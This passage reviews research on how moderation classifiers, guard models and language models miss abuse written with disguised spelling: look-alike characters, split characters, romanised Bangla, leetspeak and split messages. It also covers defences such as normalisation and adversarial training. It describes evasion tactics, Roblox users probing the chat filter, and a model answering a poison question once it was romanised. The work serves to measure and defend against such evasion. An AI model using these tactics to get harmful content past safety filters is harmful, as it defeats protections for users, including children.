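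The fall in accuracy understates how unstable the decisions are, because newly correct labels offset newly wrong ones. For an operator, labelling seven more messages correctly does little to make up for missing 12 others. But the loss of 24.3% overstates how many harmful messages would get through, because it includes switches from "hostile" to "abusive", and a filter would normally block both. The rise in false negatives is a better measure of missed harm. A model may also answer differently when given the same text twice, although the researchers chose the least random setting wherever a model allowed it.

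### Warnings, images and the source of errors

In one trial, the researchers warned the models that the text might contain deliberately disguised wording. The next table shows the percentage of six models' correct decisions that stayed correct when the whole text was altered, without and with the warning. It uses the stricter set, so each figure is based on about 100 texts and differences of a few points mean little.

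| Model | Accuracy on originals | Split characters: no warning → warning | Look-alikes: no warning → warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.2 | 98.1 → 97.2 | 91.5 → 90.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0 | 83.0 → 85.6 | 66.7 → 76.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.7 | 85.6 → 87.1 | 66.7 → 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6 | 63.3 → 71.9 | 62.8 → 58.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0 | 71.2 → 76.2 | 48.0 → 64.6 |
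| Intern-S1-Pro | 66.2 | 51.9 → 75.8 | 43.3 → 53.5 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the warning. Gemini kept more than 90% of its correct decisions in every case. GPT-5.5 was more accurate on the originals but lost a third of its correct decisions on look-alikes. A test on normal text would not have shown this difference.

The warning raised the average share of correct decisions that the models kept from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for look-alikes, across all twelve models and all three ways of altering a text. Some weaker models gained much more on fully altered texts. For the two Intern models, adding examples of altered characters to the instructions helped less than the general warning.

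On fully altered texts, showing the text as an image raised the share of correct decisions kept from 66.7% to 74.1% for look-alikes but lowered it from 77.8% to 70.2% for split characters. An image contains no character codes, so it doesn't matter that カロ comes from another script. But the parts of a split character still stand apart in an image, and the model may also misread the image. The comparison is approximate because only ten of the twelve models accept images.

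To find out where errors occurred, the researchers had each model copy the text, write out the intended message and then choose a label. They classified each answer by the first step that went wrong, if any. By their main criteria, 25% of the answers failed at reading, 12% at recovering the message and 33% at judgment, while 30% passed all three steps. With looser or stricter criteria, failures at reading ranged from 17% to 34% of answers, and failures at judgment from 39% down to 27%.

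Many of the judgment errors are probably unrelated to the altered characters, since the models also mislabelled about half of the originals. About 45% of the labels on altered texts were correct, but only 30% of the answers passed all three steps, so about one correct label in three came with a faulty copy or a faulty version of the message. A model can misread part of a text and still label it correctly from the rest.

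### Korean syllable blocks

The KOTOX dataset, from *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), pairs 2,294 toxic sentences with neutral versions. A program made three altered versions of each pair, combining two, three or four kinds of change. Because the neutral sentences get the same treatment as the toxic ones, a classifier can't do well just by flagging odd spelling.

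After training on unaltered sentences, XLM-R, a multilingual classifier, had an F1 of 95 (out of 100) on the original test sentences but 54 on the altered ones. Random guessing would score about 50, since there were equal numbers of toxic and neutral sentences. After training on altered sentences instead, XLM-R scored 96 on the originals and 90 on the altered ones. However, the same program produced the training and test sentences, so the 90 shows that the model learned the program's rules for altering text, but not that it could handle new ones.

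The researchers also compared error rates for the five kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Share of texts misclassified |
|---|---|
| Similar sound | 0.27 |
| Similar look | 0.29 |
| Other script or language | 0.29 |
| Order of syllables, or spacing | 0.35 |
| Added symbols and emoji | 0.36 |

The table supports only the weak conclusion that changes to the order and spacing of syllables or added symbols may be harder for HateBERT than changes of sound. Its rates don't measure the damage done by each kind of change, for two reasons. HateBERT was trained first on English Reddit posts and then on KOTOX, and its F1 was only 77 even on unaltered Korean. Every text also combines at least two kinds of change, so one error counts against several rows.

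Korean readers restored altered sentences much better than language models did. Three native speakers scored 82 on 500 sentences, using chrF, which measures character n-gram overlap with the original from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 scored 53 after seeing five examples, and a version of Qwen2.5 trained on the dataset scored 36. Three models trained on KOTOX scored between 34 and 40 on the generated sentences, but between 22 and 31 on 144 disguised reviews that people had posted on sites such as Agoda and Google Maps. The generated changes were therefore no harder to reverse than real ones.

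### Bangla in Latin letters

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tests requests to a chatbot instead of social media posts. Its test set contains 2,049 requests, each written in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a mixed form that replaces about 40% of the Bangla words with English, Hindi or Urdu words. Six general language models, three guard models and the researchers' own classifier, also called BanglaShield, classified the requests. The table shows the percentage of unsafe requests that each model labelled safe.

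| Model | Bangla script | Mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six language models | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| BanglaShield | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Mixing languages made little difference to most models, but writing Bangla in Latin letters nearly doubled PolyGuard's misses and more than doubled IndicGuard's. Llama Guard 3 seems to improve with Latin letters because it flagged more requests overall, including 19.8% of safe ones, up from 1.0% in Bangla script.

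The number of unsafe requests labelled safe in Bangla script depends partly on how strictly one defines "unsafe". The instructions to the six language models named four labels (safe, offensive, harmful and severe) without defining them, and it may be reasonable to label a merely offensive request safe. The increase from 47.0% to 63.4% is more reliable, because the requests and their labels are the same in both forms.

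When requests changed from Bangla script to Latin letters, Gemma 4 lost the correct label on 3.1% of all requests and gained it on 2.4%, so its accuracy hardly changed. Command A+ lost it on 12.7% and gained it on only 0.7%. That looks more like a failure to understand the text than random switching between labels, and Kabir and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from Command A+'s answers to offensive requests. Changing the script also affected the models' replies. GPT-4.1 mini refused to say how much poison would kill a fox when the question was in Bangla script, but answered when it was in Latin letters.

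BanglaShield's own results are impressive for a classifier with 237 million parameters, but the test probably overstates its performance. Of the 698 safe requests in the test set, 576 are product complaints that a program turned into customer questions with fixed templates. A classifier trained on such questions can recognise them by their style rather than by whether they are dangerous. The same translation model also produced the romanised text for both training and testing, whereas real users spell romanised Bangla in many different ways. Nobody checked the model's romanised text by hand.

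Training on Bangla script prepared the classifier fairly well for mixed text but not for text in Latin letters. A version trained only on Bangla script had a macro F1 of 87.2 on that script, 76.3 on mixed text and 39.4 on Latin letters. A version trained only on Latin letters scored 80.2 on them and 44.7 on Bangla script. The classifier did well on all three forms only when it was trained on all of them.

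### Context, custom and frequency

A paired test isolates the effect of the written form and removes most of the effect of a disputed label, because the same label applies to both versions. To get this control, researchers test each message on its own, while a moderator may see the whole conversation. Friends who call each other "idiot" in every message are not abusing each other, and a harmless-looking reply can be cruel in context. Guo and colleagues left out comments that were unclear without context, and Wang and colleagues list longer conversations, screenshots and emoji among their test's gaps.

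Customs also differ between platforms. The Korean researchers drew their rules partly from reviews on travel sites, and one of their examples mentions something only Koreans can decipher. This suggests that some reviewers disguise their spelling to keep hosts or translation software from understanding a complaint, rather than to get abuse past a filter. Odd spelling would be a poor sign of harm on such a site. Wang and colleagues warn against treating unusual writing as harmful in itself, since dialect, creative typography and mixed scripts all produce it.

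Like the English tests with generated misspellings, these tests don't measure how often people write in each form, so the shares used here are hypothetical. If half of all unsafe Bangla requests were in Latin letters, the extra 16.4 points of them that the average language model misses would reduce its overall recall by about 8 points. If only 1% of harmful Chinese messages consisted entirely of altered characters, an extra 12.5 points of misses among them would reduce overall recall by about 0.1 points.

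## Observations of moderation services in use

Unlike a fixed dataset, a moderation service in use changes between tests. Its operator retrains it, often without notice, and its users change how they write when they see what it blocks. Researchers can observe changes in the service by sending it the same texts year after year, and changes in users' writing by reading what people write after a filter has stopped them. Both methods offer less control than a laboratory test, but they involve the services and writers that operators actually deal with.

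### Nine comments on Perspective

Outside researchers have tested Perspective repeatedly over a longer period than any other moderation service. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine comments about climate change, Brexit and the US election from Perspective's demonstration website. They respelled the insults by hand, repeating a letter, swapping two letters, putting a full stop inside a word or adding spaces between the letters. One comment about climate change ended "you're an idiot", and changing the last word to "idiiot" lowered its toxicity score from 84% to 20%. The other eight scores fell by 62 to 84 percentage points, to 17% or less.

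The researchers also negated the insult in the climate comment, but it still scored 73% when it ended "you're not an idiot". Perspective's score evidently depended mostly on individual words, so it was high for a denied insult and low for a misspelled one, the reverse of how any reader would judge them.

Hosseini and colleagues describe a sender who tries one change after another until the score drops, so these results don't show how an ordinary typo affected a score in 2017. They note that Perspective was fairly robust to toxic words with random misspellings. But a change that worked in one comment also worked in others with the same word, so a sender had to find it only once. Perspective gave most misspelled and random words the same score, 34%, which would be expected if the model replaced every unfamiliar word with a single unknown token.

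In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues submitted the same nine comments again, in both forms. The "idiiot" comment now scored 0.94, almost the same as the original's 0.95. But a comment with a full stop inside the word "stupid" scored only 0.38, compared with 0.92 in normal spelling. Averages by type of change show where Perspective had improved:

| Change | Comments | 2017, original → altered | 2018, original → altered |
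|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop inside a word | 5 | 0.87 → 0.11 | 0.96 → 0.61 |
| Letters repeated, swapped or spaced out | 4 | 0.83 → 0.18 | 0.92 → 0.86 |

(One of the four comments in the second row also has a full stop inside a less important word.)

In 2018, changed letters lowered scores very little, but a full stop inside an insult still lowered them by 0.36 on average. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 would have caught none of the nine altered comments in 2017. In 2018, it would have caught eight at 0.5 and five at 0.7. Nine comments are far too few for a general estimate, and the two with the lowest scores in 2018 contain the same altered word, so that one spelling accounts for much of the remaining drop in scores.

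The original comments also scored higher in 2018, by 0.09 on average, but the altered comments gained 0.58, so a general rise in scores can explain only a small part of the improvement. Perspective still gave some text low scores. Gröndahl and colleagues found that "You are great" scored 0.03, while the same sentence with a swear word scored 0.82.

Ye and colleagues re-scored four published examples in 2022, two of them from the original nine. The "idiiot" comment scored 0.88. A comment with a full stop inside "moron" scored 0.86, up from 0.13 in 2017 and 0.64 in 2018. The other two examples came from different papers. The score for a comment containing a swear word with one letter replaced had risen from 0.07 to 0.55, still below many thresholds. The score for a comment that disguises a politician's name with look-alike characters had risen from 0.27 to 0.74. That comment also contains "stupid"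 in normal spelling, so the model could have given it a high score without recognising the name.

*All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) also reports that the altered comments from 2017 now receive high scores, but it gives neither the scores nor the date of the check. Although the paper appeared in 2025, it says a 2018 crime happened "last year", so the check may be older than the one by Ye and colleagues.

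### Why old examples stop working

Jigsaw could have raised these scores by adding the published spellings to its training data, training the model on many similar misspellings, or switching to a model that depends less on whole words. The first method would help with "idiiot" but not with unpublished spellings. All three would raise the scores of the old examples, so re-scoring those examples can't show which one Jigsaw used.

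Two other results suggest that the improvement did not extend to every new variant. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues removed all the spaces from the nine comments and added one friendly word to each, so the test did not change spelling alone. Perspective's scores fell to between 0.15 and 0.37, although it had just done well on most of the older changes. In 2022, Perspective gave the "idiiot" comment 0.88 but still lost 14 points of recall on NoisyHate's human-written misspellings.

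Published examples are therefore useful for checking whether an operator has fixed a known fault, but they say little about unseen spellings.

Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They report that Jigsaw retrained the model without a changelog and gave researchers no way to choose an earlier version. Jigsaw announced updates in an online group but said it could not cover all of them there. In one case they cite, researchers used a later version to re-score a large collection of unchanged prompts. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

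The "idiiot" comment's score fell from 0.94 in 2018 to 0.88 in 2022, but the drop may therefore have nothing to do with spelling. Only a paired test on a single version of the model can rule out a general change in scores. Hosseini and colleagues ran such tests, as did Gröndahl and colleagues. Ye and colleagues report scores only for the altered comments, and Kahu and Ahuja report no scores.

Jigsaw eventually replaced the model with a very different one. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, Perspective uses Charformer, the byte-based transformer that Lees and colleagues described in 2022. Jigsaw claims that this model improved performance in all areas, especially on emoji and on text that switches between languages. Jigsaw does not mention misspelling on that page. A byte-based model has no unknown token, so the mechanism that probably caused the low scores in 2017 no longer applies.

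The record will end when Perspective closes in December. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service. It explains that demand for such standalone tools has fallen as AI has improved. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that research on it can continue. These scores cover only the texts in those datasets, so from January researchers won't be able to test how Perspective scores new misspellings.

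### An audit of five services

For *Lost in Moderation*, a broader audit of commercial services, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024 to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language service.

The texts came from four collections. Civil Comments has fairly long comments, and HateXplain has short, explicit posts. SBIC and ToxiGen contain a lot of implicit hate, which belittles a group without slurs or open insults. Language models generated much of ToxiGen. The services missed 2% to 28% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and 22% to 55% of those in SBIC. Google's service missed the fewest in both collections, mainly because it flagged so many texts overall, including 58% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments and 50% of those in SBIC.

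To find out why the services made mistakes, the researchers randomly sampled 5% of the wrong decisions on HateXplain and ToxiGen. The sample contained 1,086 hateful texts that a service had missed and 928 harmless ones that a service had flagged. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a score, and sorted the texts by the apparent reason for the error. The table gives the main reasons for missed texts, as a percentage of each service's sample.

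| Apparent reason | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | 23 | 24 | 28 | 19 | 24 |
| Descriptive statement | 21 | 19 | 22 | 15 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar name for the target group | 15 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Positive words | 4 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Negation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Spelling variation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Texts in the sample | 226 | 220 | 181 | 312 | 147 |

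In most of the remaining cases, the researchers were unsure or did not consider the text hateful.

Unusual spelling accounted for only about 15 of the 1,086 missed texts. The researchers conclude that spelling variations seem to present fewer challenges for these services than implicit hate does. That is a fair description of the errors in their sample, but it doesn't show that the services read misspelled words well. Let s be the share of hateful texts that contain a misspelling, m₁ the share of those that a service misses, and m₀ the share that it misses among the rest. Then

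share of misses with a misspelling = s × m₁ / (s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₀).

Suppose that a service misses 35% of the correctly spelled hateful texts. Misspelled texts make up 2.8% of its misses if 1% of the hateful texts contain a misspelling and the service misses all of those, but also if 5% contain a misspelling and it misses only 19% of those. In the second case, the service does better on misspelled texts than on the others. The audit doesn't report how many of the hateful texts were misspelled, so its figures fit both cases. ToxiGen probably contains very few misspelled texts, since language models seldom misspell words unless asked to.

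Sorting the errors also required judgment. The two researchers sorted part of the sample of missed texts independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.59. A disguised slur could plausibly count as a spelling variation or as an unfamiliar name for a group, and the second category is much larger.

In the audit's perturbation test, the researchers replaced the name of a minority with that of a majority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, to see whether the score depended on who was mentioned. They did not test misspellings this way, which would have meant replacing a correctly spelled insult with a misspelled one and comparing the scores.

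The sampled errors included more harmless texts in dialect than missed misspellings. The dialect texts made up 1% to 7% of each service's false positives, or about 50 of the 928. Dialect often has its own spellings, so a service made more sensitive to unusual spelling might flag even more of these texts. However, the two counts come from separate samples and don't show how often each error occurs on a real platform.

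These results are dated because OpenAI has since introduced a newer moderation model. Providers' documentation adds little newer evidence. OpenAI's published figures for the newer model don't separate misspelled texts from others, and Jigsaw's claims about emoji and mixed languages don't cover misspellings.

### What Roblox users write after the filter stops them

The Perspective tests and the audit measure how services respond to text, while evidence from Roblox, a gaming platform with many users under 18, shows how people respond to a service. Roblox filters chat messages before other players see them and replaces the blocked parts with number signs. Its documentation describes the filter as an AI system that uses context.

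Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded the chat windows of four popular games in 2024 and 2025, using only public servers and two age settings for each game (9+ and 13+). Text-recognition software extracted 2,040,839 messages by 105,214 users from the video. The chat filter had blocked at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%.

The researchers first looked for harmful chat that had got past the filter. A language model labelled blocks of 50 messages as safe or unsafe, and people then read some of the blocks it was most confident were unsafe. In a test on 2,000 blocks the researchers had labelled by hand, the model found 71.43% of the unsafe ones, but only 31.39% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. The researchers found many kinds of harmful chat, including grooming, harassment and threats, but could not measure exactly how much there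 was.

Most of the reported examples of visible swearing on Roblox use altered spellings, abbreviations or substitutes. The filter usually removes common swear words in normal spelling, so disguised ones make up a large share of what remains, even if few people write them. The examples therefore don't show that most people who swear on Roblox disguise the words.

A separate part of the study concerns how people try to get past the filter, and the pre-filter's recall doesn't affect it. The researchers chose users from all four games who had at least seven filtered messages, including some whose messages were nearly always filtered and some whose messages often got through. They read 12,612 messages from 94 users, an average of 134 each, and stopped when they found no new tactics in further users' messages.

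After the filter had blocked something, these users tried again in six ways:

- splitting a word or sentence across several messages
- putting the same content in a different form or order
- altering the spelling, for example by writing a word as it sounds or adding punctuation
- using a code word or abbreviation
- using leetspeak
- trying several variants to find out what the filter would allow

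The last of these resembles the procedure that Hosseini and colleagues described in 2017, although Roblox users don't see a score. They see only whether the filter has blocked part of the message, and some used that to keep adjusting their wording. One complained about the filter in the chat while looking for another way to name a blocked app.

The order of messages gives evidence of intent that spelling alone does not. If the filter blocks a word and the same user immediately writes something similar with an odd spelling, the change is probably deliberate. But the researchers can't see the blocked word, so they have to infer it from the context and what the user writes next.

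Besides misspelling words, users split text across several messages. This was the most common tactic among the users whose messages the researchers read, and a classifier that scores each message separately may miss it even if every word is spelled correctly. Some of the content, such as a name or a place, was not abusive in itself, but sharing it with a stranger could put a child at risk. A test that replaces one word in an insult does not cover split messages or the sharing of such details.

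Kaushik and Hasan give no success rates, and their study can't show how well each tactic works. A respelled word that gets through the filter is legible in the recording, but one that is caught appears only as number signs, so nobody can tell whether they hide a new spelling or the old one. Successful attempts are therefore easier to recognise than failed ones, and a simple count would make the tactics look more effective than they are.

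The examples also don't show how common these tactics are, because the researchers deliberately chose users who were likely to try to get past the filter. That is a sensible way to collect examples but a poor way to estimate a rate. The 94 users make up less than 0.1% of those in the recordings. The two million messages were enough to estimate how often the harmful words that get through are misspelled, which laboratory tests can't provide, but the researchers don't report this figure.

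The software recovered 91.76% of the manually transcribed messages from the recordings, and the recovered text was 97.44% similar to the original on average. Some apparent misspellings may therefore be software errors. Other misspellings may be missing, because the researchers treated texts that were more than 85% similar as duplicates and removed them. For example, if a user sent two long messages that differed by a single letter and the filter blocked neither, the second could have been removed.

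Many of the writers are also young. Kaushik and Hasan note that the chat contains grammatical errors, misspellings and slang that reflect early writing skills, and that they themselves may not have understood all of it. A child who writes an insult as it sounds may not know how to spell it. The same user might misspell as many words in messages that the filter did not act on.

Researchers could help separate the two explanations by comparing each user's rate of misspelling just after a filtered message with the same user's rate in other messages. If people misspell more often just after the filter stops them, especially in the words it targets, the filter is probably part of the reason. Without that comparison, the study provides good evidence that some users change their spelling to get past a filter, but not of how much filtering increases misspelling overall.

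## Experiments with defences

An operator can correct a message's spelling before classifying it, train the classifier on altered text, or choose a model that depends less on whole words. Each of these defences can raise recall on misspelled abuse, but can also make the classifier worse at ordinary text or make it flag more harmless messages. A complete trial would therefore test harmful and harmless texts in both normal and altered spelling, but few trials report results for all four groups.

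### Spell checking

A simple spell checker looks up each word in a dictionary. If the word isn't there, the program lists the dictionary words within a small edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one spelling into the other. It then picks the candidate *c* that maximises

P(c) × P(w | c),

where *w* is the word as typed. P(c) is the frequency of the candidate in ordinary text, and P(w | c) is the probability that someone who meant *c* would type *w*. For "idoit", the program finds "idiot" one swap away and restores it.

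Ye and colleagues ran four correctors on the altered words in NoisyHate: pyspellchecker, which is described above; NeuSpell, a neural network that reads the whole sentence; Google's "Did you mean" suggestions; and Microsoft's Bing spell checker. The table gives the share of words each one restored.

| Corrector | Repeated letters | Dropped letters | Digits and symbols | Mixed capitals | Capitals with a second meaning | All |
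|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.698 | 0.751 | 0.322 | 0.934 | 0.954 | 0.755 |
| pyspellchecker | 0.544 | 0.480 | 0.809 | 0.948 | 0.954 | 0.728 |
| Bing | 0.406 | 0.533 | 0.426 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.633 |
| NeuSpell | 0.294 | 0.550 | 0.448 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.583 |

Google did best overall but restored fewer than a third of the words with digits or symbols, while pyspellchecker restored 81% of them. Ye and colleagues suggest that pyspellchecker always outputs its best guess, while the other tools leave a word unchanged when their confidence is low. Guessing helps in this test because every scored word is misspelled. On a live service, the same approach would change surnames, slang and foreign words. NoisyHate can't be used to measure how often this would happen, because its sentences contain no non-standard words besides the misspellings.

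The correctors contributed little to the high scores for capitals. The researchers converted each corrected word to lower case before checking it, which alone restores a word whose only change is its capitals. Scores of 0.87 and 0.95 in that column suggest that the correctors introduced errors into some words that needed only this conversion.

Lowercasing also erases insults that depend on capitals, since "democRATs" becomes "democrats". Spelling correction based on word frequency can erase insults too. "Mroon" is one swap away from "moron" and one added letter away from "maroon", so the corrector will change it to "maroon" if that word was more common in the text used to calculate its frequencies. The corrector can also create an insult. If a student asks "what does this idio mean?", both "idiom" and "idiot" are one letter away, and a corrector that ignores the rest of the sentence will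 choose the more frequent word. It also leaves typos that are real words unchanged, such as "dub" for "dumb".

Ye and colleagues measured only how many words the correctors restored. Gröndahl and colleagues measured the effect on classification by running Autocorrect, a small Python library, on their generated typos. The F1 of the CNN+GRU network on tweet set B rose from 0.27 to 0.68, close to its original 0.76. On set C it rose only from 0.23 to 0.43, compared with 0.69 before the typos. Set C is the smallest collection, and restoring a word doesn't help if the network never saw it in training. The corrector ran on the whole test set, so these scores include any harmless tweets that it made look hateful. But the harmless tweets had no added typos, and there is no separate figure for the corrector's effect on them.

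These typos were also easy to correct, since each was a single swap inside a word. Spellings that people invent are harder to correct. The corrector that Le and colleagues added to their clean-up steps reduced the success of human variants about half as much as it reduced the success of TextBugger's variants.

### Normalisation

A normaliser applies fixed rules instead of guessing which word the writer meant. The one in *Baszta* has four:

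- replace Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters
- close up words whose letters have spaces between them
- collapse repeated letters
- turn digits and symbols back into the letters they resemble

It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged, so that a year or a price doesn't turn into letters. The classifier needs no retraining.

The developers tried the normaliser on 520 Polish requests that a chatbot should refuse, altering them in six ways. On the unaltered requests, the classifier had a macro F1 of 0.496 across its five categories (hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm). The second pair of columns shows the share of its decisions that changed when the spelling was altered.

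| Change | Macro F1, no defence | Macro F1, normalised | Decisions changed, no defence | Decisions changed, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inserted | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Letters repeated | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Polish accents dropped | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
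| Several changes combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The normaliser recovered 6.9 of the 9.1 points lost to the changes. It did worst on combined changes, recovering just over half the loss. The developers chose not to restore dropped accents because dropping them destroys information. For example, the Polish word for "court" (*sąd*) becomes the word for "orchard" (*sad*) without its accent, and only the rest of the sentence shows which one the writer meant.

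The macro F1 figures are less reliable than they look, because only four of the 520 requests are vulgar, yet vulgarity counts for a fifth of the average. If the classifier catches two of those four instead of one, with no false positives, macro F1 rises by 5.3 points, which is most of the reported gain. The number of changed decisions is better evidence because it is drawn from 2,600 decisions, one for each request and category. About 226 changed without the normaliser and about 79 with it.

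The developers call the experiment a partly closed loop because the normaliser reverses changes that they made themselves. They had also used three of the six changes to train the classifier. Every request is harmful, so the experiment doesn't measure how the normaliser affects harmless text. The rule for repeated letters is a particular risk. In English, reducing every run to a single letter would turn "good" into "god". Limiting the rule to runs of three or more would leave normal words intact but miss "idiiot".

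The developers' results on the Polish version of HateCheck do include harmless sentences, but they tested the classifier without the normaliser. The classifier caught 41% of hateful sentences with added spaces, which the developers gave as one reason for building the normaliser. It did worse on hateful sentences that relied on a slur, catching only 30%. It also flagged 33.4% of the non-hateful sentences, and its F1 was 0.644. Repeating the test with the normaliser would show how it changes both the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless ones flagged.

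The idea was tried soon after the attacks on Perspective. In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) placed a filter in front of the service that searched each comment for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms. The filter restored the plain spelling of any disguised term it found, then sent the comment on to be scored. This is less strict than a blocklist because the classifier scores the restored word in context and can still rate the comment as harmless.

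They made 1,000 variants of each of 24 toxic comments at each of two levels of disguise. At the milder level, the average score was around or below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments. With the filter, the average came within 0.03 of the original score for all but three comments, and the largest remaining gap was 0.15. At the heavier level, all but four came within 0.03, and the largest gap was 0.26. Processing took nearly twice as long, partly because of the delay in calling a second web service.

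However, Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano built their list by scoring every word of the same 24 comments, so every insult in the test was already on it. The test shows that the matching works for listed words, but an unlisted insult would still get through. The experiment also included no harmless comments with words that resemble a listed term.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer alters the spelling of training texts, keeps their labels and adds them to the originals. The classifier then learns that "1diot" points towards harm just as "idiot" does. Gröndahl and colleagues doubled each training set in this way, altering hateful and ordinary texts alike, once for each kind of change. These are the F1 scores on hateful texts for one word-based and one character-based model:

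| | CNN+GRU, tweet set B | Character logistic regression, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Normal spelling, normal training | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Leetspeak, before → after | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| Typos, before → after | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.71 |
| Spaces added, before → after | 0.43 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.71 |
| Spaces removed, before → after | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.54 → 0.75 |

Training on altered comments helps the word-based network more when each word has fewer possible altered forms. The leetspeak rule always makes the same replacements, so each word has only one leetspeak form, and the network can learn it from a single altered copy of the training data. Under the rules used, "stupid" has five possible splits and six possible typos, and a 12-letter word has 11 splits and 45 typos. One altered copy contains only some of these. Removing every space turns a comment into one long word that recurs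 only if someone posts exactly the same comment, so training on such words did not help the network. The character model recovered completely because most character sequences within the comment stay the same.

Training also did some harm. Added spaces had not affected the character model, but training on split words lowered its F1 from 0.75 to 0.71. Deleting all spaces from the training and test texts was a better defence for that model, because it left an F1 of 0.74 and spacing could no longer affect the result.

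The same program altered the training and the test texts, so the results don't show how the model handles changes it wasn't trained on. Results can be even more misleading when the training data contains the test texts themselves. *Baszta* reports that its classifier's training data contained 899 of the 900 texts in PL-Guard and 765 of the 900 altered versions. The classifier had memorised the answers, so its score on that benchmark didn't fall when the spelling changed, and the developers rightly excluded the result.

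Kurita and colleagues also measured the loss of performance on normal text. They altered words from their list of toxic vocabulary by scrambling letters, substituting look-alike characters or replacing the word with a similar one, and they repeated harmless phrases at the end of each comment to dilute the insult. Ten people rated a sample of 200 comments, and the changes did not significantly reduce how toxic the comments seemed. On Wikipedia comments, the changes lowered BERT's recall from 0.914 to 0.604, and adversarial training raised it to 0.765. On tweets, recall fell from 0.721 to 0.342 and recovered only to 0.446.

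The training reduced BERT's F1 on unaltered text by 4.6% for Wikipedia comments and 6.2% for tweets. On the Wikipedia comments, recall hardly moved (from 0.914 to 0.904), so most of the loss must be in precision. With F for F1 and r for recall,

precision = F × r / (2r − F),

which gives a drop from 0.55 to 0.51. Combined with the recall figures, that means about 15% more harmless comments flagged, all of them in their original spelling. (For the tweets, the published recall and the published change in recall contradict each other, so the same calculation isn't safe.)

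Kurita and colleagues also point out that the developer has to guess which words people will disguise. Their training data used the same list of toxic words as the test, so the classifier would have been less prepared for other disguised words.

### Learning to restore words

Kurita and colleagues avoided depending on that list by building a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover the original text from a damaged copy. They took sentences from web pages and online comments, altered 70% of the words, hid 10%, and trained a transformer to predict the original words. The transformer processes each word letter by letter and uses the surrounding words, so it can learn when "duck" is a disguised swear word. The toxicity classifier then receives the network's internal representation of each word together with an ordinary one from fastText. The developer still has to choose the kinds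 of change to train on, but doesn't have to choose the words.

The gain was modest. When the test altered only spelling, recall on Wikipedia comments fell by 28% for the classifier built on this network and by 33% for BERT. With adversarial training, the losses were 21% for the new classifier and 24% for BERT. The added harmless phrases hurt the new classifier more than they hurt BERT.

Without adversarial training, averaging the two models' probabilities gave a recall of 0.725 on fully altered Wikipedia comments, while neither model alone got much above 0.60. The pair's F1 was 0.590, slightly lower than that of either model, and by the formula above its precision was about 0.50, compared with 0.59 for BERT alone. The pair caught more abuse largely by flagging more comments overall, which a lower threshold might also have achieved. The combination was clearly better only after adversarial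 training, with a recall of 0.799 and an F1 of 0.628.

### Rewriting the message several times

Chai and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write several new versions of each message with the same meaning. Several classifiers score the message and its rewrites, and a weighted average of the scores determines the result. The idea is that an altered spelling fools a classifier on the original text but not on the rewrites. For example, if a misspelled insult scores only 0.1 but five rewrites score 0.8 each, the unweighted average is 0.68, which is above a threshold of 0.5.

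In the full system, a classifier gets less weight if its scores vary a lot between versions of the same message, and a version gets less weight if the classifiers score it differently. A small neural network then adjusts these weights. The researchers train the classifiers and this network in turn on altered texts, using separate data for each so that the network doesn't learn to give high weight to classifiers that have memorised their training examples. They report better accuracy under attack on hate speech, rumours and extremist content. They also prove a lower limit on the probability of catching an altered text, and this limit rises with the number of rewrites.

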